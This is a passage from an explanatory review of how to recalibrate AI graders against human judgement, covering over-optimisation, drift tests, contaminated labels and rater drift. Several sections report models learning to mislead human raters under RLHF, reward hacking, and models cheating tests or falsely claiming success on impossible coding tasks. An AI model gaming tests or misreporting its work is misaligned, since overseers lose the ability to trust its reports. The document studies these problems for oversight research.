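|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 20 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 14 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 5 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 9 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 5 | 100% |

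Full recovery took a third as many expert grades as direct training for stories and a tenth as many for plans. For stories, 80% recovery took as few as a twentieth as many grades. Ye and Benton attribute the incomplete recovery in story runs with fewer grades mainly to training that became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might have prevented.

Even with these large savings, the remaining work would be a lot for people to do. If a careful critique of a 1,000-word story takes half an hour, the 3,000 critiques that start the ultra-light run would take 1,500 hours, and each update would take another 750. Starting with far fewer critiques may not work. Fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the grader agree with the expert less than it had with no training, and agreement recovered only with more critiques and repeated passes over them.

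The expert's written critiques mattered a great deal. Ye and Benton trained another grader on as many stories as in the heavy setting, but only to predict the expert's score. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the policy was over-optimising against it again. A grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both, and recovered about 80% with only the ultra-light amount of data.

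One explanation is that the grader learns from a critique why a story is weak. Many rules could produce a score of 58, including shortcuts such as penalising long sentences, but a critique that identifies an unmotivated ending eliminates most of them. However, the score-only grader also had to score without writing any reasons, so it lacked both the expert's explanations and the chance to think. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, though, reasoning prevented a collapse only when the grader had learned it from the expert, which suggests that the content of the critiques matters.

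All of this evidence comes from an AI expert on two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Ye and Benton say that results differed more between methods than between repeated runs, although when over-optimisation began varied a lot between runs. No person rated the finished stories or plans, so a recovery of 100% means only that the AI expert's scores reached the level achieved by direct training.

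### Which outputs should the expert read?

Ye and Benton found that spending scarce expert time on the outputs that are hardest to grade improved the grader's agreement with the expert no more than choosing outputs at random, both at the start of training and after the policy had changed. They tested two ways of choosing hard outputs when writing new prompts for the grader. One chose the outputs whose grades varied most when the weak grader scored them repeatedly. The other chose those on which the weak grader and the expert disagreed most.

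A likely reason is that a prompt can hold only five to ten critiques. Two prompts written from the same critiques differed more in quality than the selection methods' averages did, so chance differences in the writing outweighed any benefit from better examples. Selecting by disagreement also saves no expert time, because the expert must grade the whole pool (about 100 outputs) to find the disagreements.

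Choosing what to label can help when the labels train a reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using human choices simulated by a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemma model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A second reward model, trained on the simulated choices, had 100 small additional networks that each estimated which response in a pair people would choose, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which those estimates varied most. Combined with continuous updates to the Gemma model and the second reward model, this method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match conventional training on 200,000.

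The two studies measured different kinds of uncertainty. A grader that scores a story 60, then 70, then 55 may just be noisy, and a critique of that story won't necessarily reduce the noise. Disagreement among models trained on the same labels is more likely to mean that the labels don't yet settle the question. Asghari and colleagues also had thousands of labels instead of ten, so better choices had more opportunity to improve the results.

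The comparison by Asghari and colleagues also bears on how often to recalibrate. Conventional training collected all choices between responses from the starting policy. A periodic version collected 25,600 choices, retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch, and repeated this with responses from the new policy. A continuous version updated both models after every 64 choices. Both versions did much better than conventional training. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods help more, but each period requires a complete retraining, and they designed the continuous version to avoid this.

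Earlier continuous-feedback methods collapsed after some number of batches, even though the reward model kept receiving fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal. If that change alone was enough, some collapses that look like grader drift may come from how the policy is updated, and more human labels would not prevent those.

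### Continue from the current policy or start again?

After correcting the grader, a developer can keep training the current policy or train a new one from the original starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these choices over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. Instead of humans, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm*, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps, long enough to over-optimise badly in the first round. They repeated nearly every configuration eight times.

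The gap between the trained reward model and the stand-in human narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every setup the researchers tried, and part of it was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full range of scores from the two models, the mismatch shrank at first within each round, then grew again as the policy moved further from its starting point.

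Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, but this may be partly because the pooled set was larger, reaching four times the size of the newest set by the fourth round. With the total held constant, sampling labels from every round did slightly better than using only the newest ones, so old labels are still worth keeping. Using only the newest labels was in turn much better than stopping after one round, even though the number of labels was the same.

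Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, though it discards whatever the policy had properly learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and in the third and fourth rounds their average score from the stand-in human never rose above zero. As a compromise, starting each round from a blend of earlier and later weights produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

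Correcting the grader late is difficult partly because the policy has lost its variety. Suppose a policy has learned to put a dream in 99% of its stories, and the corrected grader now penalises dreams. Training compares eight stories on the same topic, and all eight contain a dream with probability

$$0.99^8\approx 0.92.$$

When every story in a group has a dream, the penalty falls on all of them equally and has no effect. About 8% of groups include a story without a dream, compared with 99% when half of all stories have dreams. With eight topics per training step, most steps would contain no information about dreams. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of their continued policies to a loss of randomness during long training.

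The grader also becomes harder to correct. After 350 training steps in the story experiment, the grader generally agreed with the expert less when using prompts rewritten with fresh critiques than it had with the first prompts at the start. Quality can also collapse suddenly when stories become incoherent or far too long. One of Ye and Benton's runs collapsed at step 700 as the outputs quickly grew longer and began switching languages.

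Their fine-tuned graders nevertheless recovered the full gain without restarting the policy. This may be because those updates came before serious damage, whereas Wolf and colleagues let each round run well past its peak. When Ye and Benton also trained new policies from scratch, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the grader from the first round did not. All three agreed about equally well with the expert on the starting policy's stories. They differed only after several hundred steps, when the later graders benefited from having been trained on critiques of similar stories. A developer who restarts therefore still benefits from the labels collected on the abandoned policy.

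Repeating the cycle is not guaranteed to produce a grader that no longer needs correcting. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models whose predictions change their future training data. Under its conditions, repeated retraining converges on a model that further retraining would not change. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the new data. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy.

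### How long does a correction last?

These experiments use a stand-in whose tastes are fixed, but a study of computer-generated music offers some evidence from real listeners. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 17,500 human-rated pairs of clips, some of them from Music Arena, a site where people compare two pieces generated from the same prompt. The model agreed with listeners on 72% of held-out Music Arena votes from the training period, but on only 54% of 799 votes from February and March 2026, barely better than chance.

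Much of the trouble came from new music generators, which the reward model consistently overrated or underrated. Kim and colleagues corrected this by giving each generator $s$ an offset $\beta_s$, so that the predicted probability of clip $a$ beating clip $b$ becomes

$$\sigma\big((r(a)-\beta_{s_a})-(r(b)-\beta_{s_b})\big).$$

The correction sets the offset of one familiar generator to zero and estimates the others from recent votes. On a February–March subset where the uncorrected model scored 55%, correcting it with 30 votes raised agreement by about 3 percentage points, and using 100 votes raised it by about 5. Retraining the reward model with 250 extra votes gave 57%, no better than correcting it with 10 votes.

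They then applied the February–March offsets to 397 votes from April. The table shows agreement with listeners, averaged over ten repeats, for these offsets and for offsets estimated from other April votes.

| Votes used to estimate the offsets | February–March offsets | April offsets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| 30 | 61.1% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| 200 | 61.9% | 63.3% |
| 598 | 64.2% | – |

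The old correction made the reward model worse with 30 to 200 votes, and neither harmed nor measurably improved it with all 598. Thirty votes spread over the 11 generators in the February–March data give each generator about five appearances, which is very little data for estimating an offset. Agreement rose by as much as 19 points for some generators and fell by up to 10 for others.

April's own votes didn't help either, so the results don't show that a correction expires within a month. The uncorrected model was already at 64%, so offsets of this kind may have had little left to fix. Kim and colleagues also note that 35% of the April votes were ties or rejections of both clips, a sign that listeners found the choices hard. The safer lesson is to check whether a correction is needed before applying it.

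The study has limited relevance to training a single policy. Nobody was training the generators against this reward model, so the month-to-month changes came from new products. The correction also applies a single offset to each generator. That helps when comparing generators, but the offset cancels when the grader compares several outputs from the same generator, so it would not change what a policy learns.

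### What it costs to notice a change

Before deciding whether to recalibrate, a developer needs to know whether the grader still agrees with people. Suppose it agreed with them on 80% of pairs in one round and the developer wants to detect a fall to 75% in the next. Each round uses fresh pairs from the current policy. With agreement rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of human-labelled pairs needed per round is approximately

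$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result here is about 1,100 pairs per round.

| Agreement falls from 80% to | Human-labelled pairs per round |
|---|---|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 78% | 6,500 |

The 1,100 labels in the middle row would cost between $1,100 and $11,000 per round, using Lambert's range of $1 to $10 per human judgement. Ye and Benton needed a similar number, on the order of 1,000 expert grades, to estimate cleanly how well the grader's advantages correlated with the expert's.

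A developer who tests after every round will also get more false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the level to 0.5% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but raises the number of pairs needed from 1,100 to about 1,850. Comparing each round only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If agreement falls by two points per round, a test with 1,100 pairs has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting each drop. After five rounds, agreement has fallen ten points, which a comparison with the first round would almost certainly detect.

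Checking whether the grader itself has changed takes less human labeling if you use a frozen set of outputs, as described earlier. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes choosing a human-labeled set before monitoring begins and keeping it out of the grader's calibration. The same labels can be used in every round, and comparing two versions of a grader on identical items removes much of the random variation. If the fall from 80% to 75% comes from the grader becoming wrong on 7.5% of items and becoming right on 2.5%, about 310 items are enough to detect it. But a frozen set can't show that a policy has learned to write things the grader misjudges, which is the usual danger in training.

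Developers can also track quality instead of agreement by having experts score individual stories. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), two checks of 100 stories each have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4 points in the average. This takes far less human grading than 1,100 pairs. However, the grader's bias starts to grow while quality is still improving, so this check detects the problem later. By then the policy may already have lost some of the variety it needs to recover.

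### Fixed schedules and triggers

A developer can update the grader on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of a problem. Ye and Benton waited for signs of a problem with prompted graders, which broke down at unpredictable points, and used a fixed schedule for fine-tuned ones, which lasted longer. They report that the fine-tuned graders worked with any reasonable interval. But their intervals ranged from 250 steps for plans to 800 for stories, and the grader that was trained only on scores failed within 200 steps, so no single interval would suit every grader.

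Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared scheduled and error-triggered prompt updates for graders that monitor a chatbot. They used 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The grader scored a stream of 500 conversation turns, and the system could rewrite the grader's prompt using the human ratings seen so far. The schedule spaced updates increasingly far apart, at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The trigger started an update when the average error over the most recent ratings passed a threshold. It then cleared its record, so the next update had to wait for enough new ratings.

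Repeated prompt updates could restore the grader's accuracy after the researchers shifted the distribution of human scores in the stream. But no single timing or method of updating worked best in every setting. The experiments also made triggers easier to use, because a human rating was available immediately for every turn. In training, a trigger based on human judgement needs its own supply of labels. Updating at expanding intervals also looks risky in training, because the longest gaps would come late, when the policy has had the most time to find the grader's weaknesses.

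*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed grader that checks the short texts explaining why a service recommends a title. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles, where drift is most likely. The developers compare the grader and each human rater with the majority label, and re-tune the grader only if it falls outside the range of the human raters. The grader stayed within that range throughout a large online test.

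That is encouraging, but 300 labels are too few to rule out a moderate decline. By the calculation above, comparing two weekly samples of 300 would detect a fall from 80% to 75% only about 31% of the time. The acceptable range also widens when the raters disagree more, which avoids blaming the grader for hard cases but makes a real decline harder to detect in those weeks. Reading the samples also repeatedly revealed kinds of failure that the agreement figures would not have shown.

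Triggers can make better use of labels by accumulating evidence across rounds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests standard methods from industrial quality control, including the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In a simple version, let $e_t$ be 1 if the grader disagrees with the person on label $t$ and 0 if it agrees. The developer keeps a running total,

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+e_t-0.225\big),$$

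and recalibrates when it passes a limit. The 0.225 lies halfway between the 20% disagreement of a healthy grader and the 25% that would cause concern. While the grader is healthy, the total tends to fall back to zero. After a decline, it rises by 0.025 per label on average. With a limit of 15, a standard approximation gives more than 10,000 labels between false alarms and an average of 450 to 500 labels before the alarm after a sudden fall to 75%. This assumes that the healthy rate is already well known, and that the labels come from a random sample of current outputs.

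Some triggers need no human labels. A program can detect that stories have tripled in length or switched to another language, as happened in the run that collapsed at step 700. Such checks take almost no compute and could run at every step, but they catch only faults that someone has thought to measure. It seems reasonable to use them alongside a fixed schedule of human checks. It also seems reasonable to save copies of the policy often, so that even after a late alarm the developer can go back to the last good copy without losing much training, instead of trying to repair a damaged one.

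### Separate labels for correcting and checking

A grader looks better than it is when developers measure it on the same labels that they used to correct it. Suppose a developer writes 20 rubrics whose true correlations with the expert have a standard deviation of 0.1, then measures each correlation with an independent error that has the same standard deviation. The highest measured correlation will on average be 0.13 above that rubric's true correlation, because the developer selected the rubric partly for its lucky error. An error of 0.1 is realistic with about 100 labels. With 800, the error shrinks to about 0.035 and the exaggeration to about 0.02. Fine-tuning on the labels could exaggerate agreement much more, since the grader can partly memorise them.

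Targeted samples, such as pairs on which graders disagree, are suitable for correction, but checking overall agreement requires a random sample of the policy's current outputs, or one with known sampling weights.

The same label can be used to measure drift and then to correct the grader, as long as the measurement comes first. The weekly system for recommendation explanations uses new labels to measure drift, then adds them to the pool for training and validation. This works if the next check uses new labels. *PromptOps* is less strict by default. It writes the new prompt from the ratings received since the last update and tests it on the ratings that shaped the previous prompt. That test can show whether the new prompt has broken something that used to work, but it is a poor estimate of accuracy on new cases. The fixed set in *Who Drifted* must never be used for correction, because a grader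 adjusted to fit those items would pass the test even if it had become worse elsewhere.

Ye and Benton reused expert labels for their prompted graders. The 100 stories that the expert scored to check for a decline joined the pool from which they drew validation stories for choosing the next rubrics. Those validation stories also came from 50 of the 150 topics on which they evaluated the finished policy. With 800 validation grades, any exaggeration from this overlap was probably small, and the prompted graders recovered only about a third of the gain anyway. A developer with a few hundred human labels would have much less protection, and would do better to set aside some prompts that are not used to choose a grader or decide when to stop.

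## Is human judgement a stable enough standard to calibrate against?

Recalibration compares the grader's verdicts with people's, so any fault in the human verdicts carries over to the result. For example, if raters become more generous between two rounds, a policy that has got worse can look as good as before.

### The same idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) looked for such changes among 63 researchers at Duke University. A language model wrote 100 research ideas for each researcher, based on that person's publications, and an AI grader chose six. The researcher rated the six from 0 to 10, along with a control idea from a recent paper in the same field. Zhang, Wang and Chen then adjusted the grader to fit these ratings and had it choose six ideas from the same 100 again. About three weeks later, the researcher rated the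 new selection and the same control idea, without having been warned that the control would reappear.

The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, which would normally count as evidence that adjusting the grader had worked. But the control idea, which had not changed at all, scored 0.44 points higher. The corrected gain is

$$\big(\bar H_2^{\text{new}}-\bar H_1^{\text{old}}\big)-\big(\bar H_2^{\text{control}}-\bar H_1^{\text{control}}\big),$$

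where $\bar H_1$ and $\bar H_2$ are average human ratings in the two rounds. It comes to about −0.16.

The data support a weaker claim than Zhang, Wang and Chen's conclusion that the improvement was transient. The rise in the control idea's rating could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the adjusted grader may have helped, harmed or had no effect. The two selections also shared an average of 2.78 of their six ideas, which diluted any real difference. Among the ideas that appeared in only one selection, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which is also too small to distinguish from zero.

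One control idea per person was too few. The study's figures imply that a researcher's two ratings of the same idea typically differed by a couple of points, so only a shift of more than 4.4 points would be clear evidence that one person had changed their mind. For an 80% chance of detecting a real average shift of 0.44 points, the study would have needed about 200 raters with one control each, or its 63 raters with three or four each.

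Even so, the study gives developers good reason to repeat some items in every calibration round. This takes a few extra judgements, and without it a developer cannot tell whether scores rose because the policy improved or because raters became more generous. The repeated items should resemble the others. In this study they were written by people and scored well above the AI ideas, so three weeks of reading AI ideas might have made them look better by contrast. Subtracting that change from the AI ideas' ratings would then correct too much. A developer could avoid this by mixing some of the policy's own earlier outputs into each batch, using enough of them that raters are unlikely to remember any one.

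If raters become uniformly more generous, comparisons between two stories are unaffected because both scores rise equally. But the added generosity can hide an equal fall in quality from checks on average scores, such as the one Ye and Benton used to decide when to recalibrate. A change in what raters value would be worse, because it would alter which story wins. Zhang, Wang and Chen tested for this by estimating how much each of eight criteria contributed to the overall rating, and found no significant change between rounds.

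Rating the criteria separately did not make people more consistent, however. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, researchers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.63 for acceptability but only 0.28 for clarity. Clarity was nonetheless among the criteria that counted most towards the overall rating, which had a reliability of 0.59. By a standard formula, even a grader that predicted each person's long-run average rating exactly would correlate with a single set of ratings at only about $\sqrt{0.59}\approx0.77$, so a developer who keeps recalibrating to get a higher figure is fitting noise.

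### Preferences that follow the model

If reading AI output changes what people like, the training loop itself moves the standard. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that this happens, including a finding that biased writing assistants shifted their users' opinions, and they analyse a mathematical model of the process. In each round, an AI model produces several candidates and users pick one. They pick candidate $x$ with a probability proportional to

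$$e^{\tau\,w_t\cdot\varphi(x)},$$

where $\varphi(x)$ describes the candidate's features, $w_t$ is how much users currently like each feature, and τ is how decisively they choose. The developer retrains the model on the picks. Users' tastes then move towards the average features $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$ of the new outputs, at a speed β:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}.$$

If users' picks are the only training data, a kind of output with a large enough head start takes over completely. A model that starts with mostly dream stories, and readers who like them, could end up with only dream stories and readers who want nothing else. Those readers would report no problem in a survey. With a different start, the same process could have produced equally contented readers of detective stories. Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough fixed reference data removes this dependence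 on the starting point.

One experiment tested this with an image generator, ten image categories and simulated users. When users initially liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially liked cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of categories.

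These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, because β was only 0.01. Over 20 rounds, tastes could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output, and users already favoured the category that won. Repeated selection would have produced much the same result if tastes had never changed. The 90% figure is also not a general threshold. With choices as decisive as in the experiment (τ = 5), the proof guarantees a single outcome only if users' picks make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data.

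Fixed reference data also holds the model to old tastes when people have good reasons for new ones. A developer could test whether exposure to the policy's output has changed the raters by giving the same items to newcomers who have not been reading that output and comparing the two groups' ratings.

### Labels that people did not write

An anchor is useful because the training loop cannot alter it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, gives reason to doubt that this is always true of paid human labels. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said people had been fired for using AI to do the work, and one contractor admitted doing this and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that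 its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

These accounts are anonymous and give no overall rate, so the share of bad labels is unknown, but an example can show the effect of a given share. The grader in the earlier example agreed with people on 80% of pairs and overrated a new model by 8 percentage points. Suppose raters had used an AI model to produce a quarter of the "human" labels, and that model gave the same verdicts as the grader. Measured agreement would rise to 85% and measured bias would shrink to 6 points, even though the grader had not changed.

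Random clicking instead lowers measured agreement, which would fall to 72.5% if a quarter of the labels were random. The two faults can cancel out. With 15% of labels copied from an AI and 10% random, agreement would still be 80%, and no one could tell from that figure that a quarter of the labels were worthless.

Contractors who use AI are hard to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI-detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so they don't help when a contractor just picks the better of two responses. Test questions with known answers should expose people who click at random, but someone who consults a good language model would probably pass them.

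A more reliable remedy is to have a small group label under supervision, on computers without access to AI, and compare their labels with those of the larger workforce. Supervising everyone who labels training data would be expensive, but a calibration check needs only hundreds or a few thousand judgements. AI assistance is not a fault in itself if it is open, as it was for Skywork's annotators, but hidden use leads the developer to believe the labels are an independent check on AI when they are not.

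### What raters are able to check

Conscientious people can also approve wrong answers, and training can make this more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a story, or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the stories and 18% for the programs.

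*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, later examined the code and found another explanation for the story results. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an answer sounded. The policy saw only the opening, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 89% of cases. When Fluri and colleagues gave both models the whole story, used a newer Llama model as the policy and let it reason before answering, the policy's accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell.

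Their repeat covered only one of the original set-ups and did not include the human study. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier research had lacked it too. Fluri and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that the original experiment shows how strong this effect is in ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further evidence that RLHF makes models more indifferent to truth.

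The dispute and Skywork's tests of its annotators both show how much a human standard depends on what the raters can see. People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by its presentation, which a policy can learn to improve. For calibration, an hour of a rater's time may therefore be better spent checking three answers properly than reading twenty.

### Good selections with bad results

People can select well and still make a model worse if the model's outputs pass through another model before returning as training data. Earlier theory predicts that when a single model trains on its own outputs, more human selection brings it closer to human preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that also train on each other's outputs. In each round, both train on a mixture of real data, unselected AI outputs and AI outputs that people have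 selected.

The analysis assumes that each model has a single best solution for any set of training data, that small changes in the data have small effects, and that there is enough real data for repeated training to settle down. Large language models do not meet the first of these conditions. Under these assumptions, let $J$ be the average score that a model's users would give its outputs once training has settled, and λ the share of human-selected data in its training. Then

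$$\frac{dJ}{d\lambda}=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\;\nabla J\cdot(S\,u).$$

Here $u$ is the direction in which the selected data push the model's parameters, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would please users most. The matrix $S$ describes how feedback between the models changes the effect of that push. Even if $u$ points in roughly the same direction as $\nabla J$, $Su$ may not.

In an invented example, human selection makes a model's stories 1 point clearer but 3 points less vivid, and its users care only about clarity. A second model trains on these stories, and the first model then trains on the second one's writing. If each lost point of vividness lowers the first model's clarity by half a point through this loop, the net effect on clarity is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its stories end up less clear than they would have been with no selection.

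The paper's numerical example is flawed. With its figures, each pass through both models multiplies deviations in one direction by −1.64, so training would diverge instead of reaching the point the formula describes. The experiments are better evidence. In a simplified system with 24 parameters per model, the results matched the formula, and strong coupling turned the effect on the second model from positive to negative.

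Another experiment used two image generators, one whose simulated users liked warm colours and one whose simulated users liked cool colours. Zhang, Wei and Zhang added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 that the warm-colour model trained on in each round. This helped when no more than 30% of that model's synthetic data came from the cool-colour model, but did harm in a setting where the share was larger. The harm is not very surprising, since some of the added images came from the cool-colour model.

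A third experiment, with two small language models, did not show the reversal. One model summarised articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on the other's kind of text, and their scores on their own tasks barely changed. All the experiments also used formulas instead of human selectors. The result is therefore best taken as a reason to record which model wrote each output and whose preferences selected it, especially for pooled collections like Skywork's.

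### Whose judgement an average represents

Real raters disagree too. The three professionals who compared stories for Motwani and colleagues disagreed on 29% of pairs. The usual training methods reduce each disagreement to a single label or score, which can hide what kind of disagreement it was.

Suppose 60% of labels favour a spare story over a lush one. Every reader might be nearly undecided and choose the spare story 60% of the time, or 60% of readers might always choose it and 40% never. The standard reward-model loss gives the spare story the same lead in both cases, $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, and the policy learns to write sparely. Hardly anyone minds if readers are undecided, but if they are divided, two in five get stories they consistently dislike.

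Asking readers to judge the same pair twice can show whether they are undecided or firmly divided. In both cases, two different readers agree only 52% of the time. Undecided readers also repeat their own answer only 52% of the time, whereas firmly divided readers always repeat theirs. A developer who collects one label per pair cannot distinguish the two cases, however many pairs there are.

Average grades also penalise work that divides opinion. A strange story that half of readers grade 9 and half grade 3 averages 6. A competent but forgettable story that is nobody's favourite ranks higher if everyone grades it 6.5.

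Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's majority preferences. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model gives each story one number, so its scores will conflict with the majority preference on at least one pair.

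The developer has to decide whose taste should count, preferably by asking who will use the model, because more labels cannot settle that question. The developer then has to report agreement separately for each group of raters. Where tastes clearly differ, the prompt could name the intended audience so that the grader can apply a different standard for each audience.

### Work that people cannot judge

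For a short story, what the chosen readers think after a careful reading is close to being the standard itself. A medical explanation or a research result can be wrong even if every reader approves. If $T$ is the score that an output deserves on the facts, the grader's error is

$$G-T=(G-H)+(H-T).$$

Calibration against people reduces $G-H$, but leaves $H-T$, the error in human judgement, as it was.

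In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this second error could be very dangerous if AI agents do much of the research on making more advanced AI safe, as is planned. That research includes what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a laboratory test of honesty helps predict how a model will behave once people rely on it.

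Training on human approval changes which errors remain. In an invented example, 20% of an agent's reports contain an obvious error, 20% a subtle one, and 60% none. Reviewers reject 90% of the reports with obvious errors and 10% of those with subtle ones. They approve the other 80% of reports, and a quarter of those are wrong. Training then eliminates the obvious errors, leaving 75% of reports sound and 25% with subtle errors. Approval rises to 97.5%, but 23% of approved reports are still wrong. Fewer of the agent's reports contain errors, but reviewers now catch only a tenth of the faulty ones, down from half, and the higher approval rate is a poor measure of how far they can trust an approved report.

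Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden errors. An agent may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers do not look for them. Its arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, so ten reports that agree may be little more evidence than one. Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments, but here the experiment that reveals the error could be the release of a dangerous system.

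Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about future systems, and they have limited evidence from current ones. They cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to detect because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. The argument also does not apply to every task without an answer key, since Bowkis and colleagues think people can give a reliable training signal on writing.

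One response is to have AI help the human judges. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and point out each other's mistakes, so the judge only has to assess the point that decides the dispute. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training on AI feedback. Other proposals break a difficult question into easier ones, have people answer those, and combine the answers.

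Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to these methods. First, existing proposals assume that one person can answer each smaller question correctly, but some of these questions will still need judgement, and experts may disagree about the answers. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in this field. Second, the answers are hard to combine. If five of them rest on the same doubtful assumption, treating them as independent makes the conclusion look far more certain than it is.

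Another response is to train models on tasks that people or programs can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't check. A model that learns to predict the results of past honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. This is hard to confirm, because measuring how well the model designs tests requires the judgement that is missing. If the past tests measured honesty badly, the model may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

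Researchers can test both replies where the truth is already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot. Non-experts would use the method under test, and the experts' verdicts would show whether it worked. They also suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended. Such tests would measure $H-T$ directly, at least for problems that somebody has already solved.
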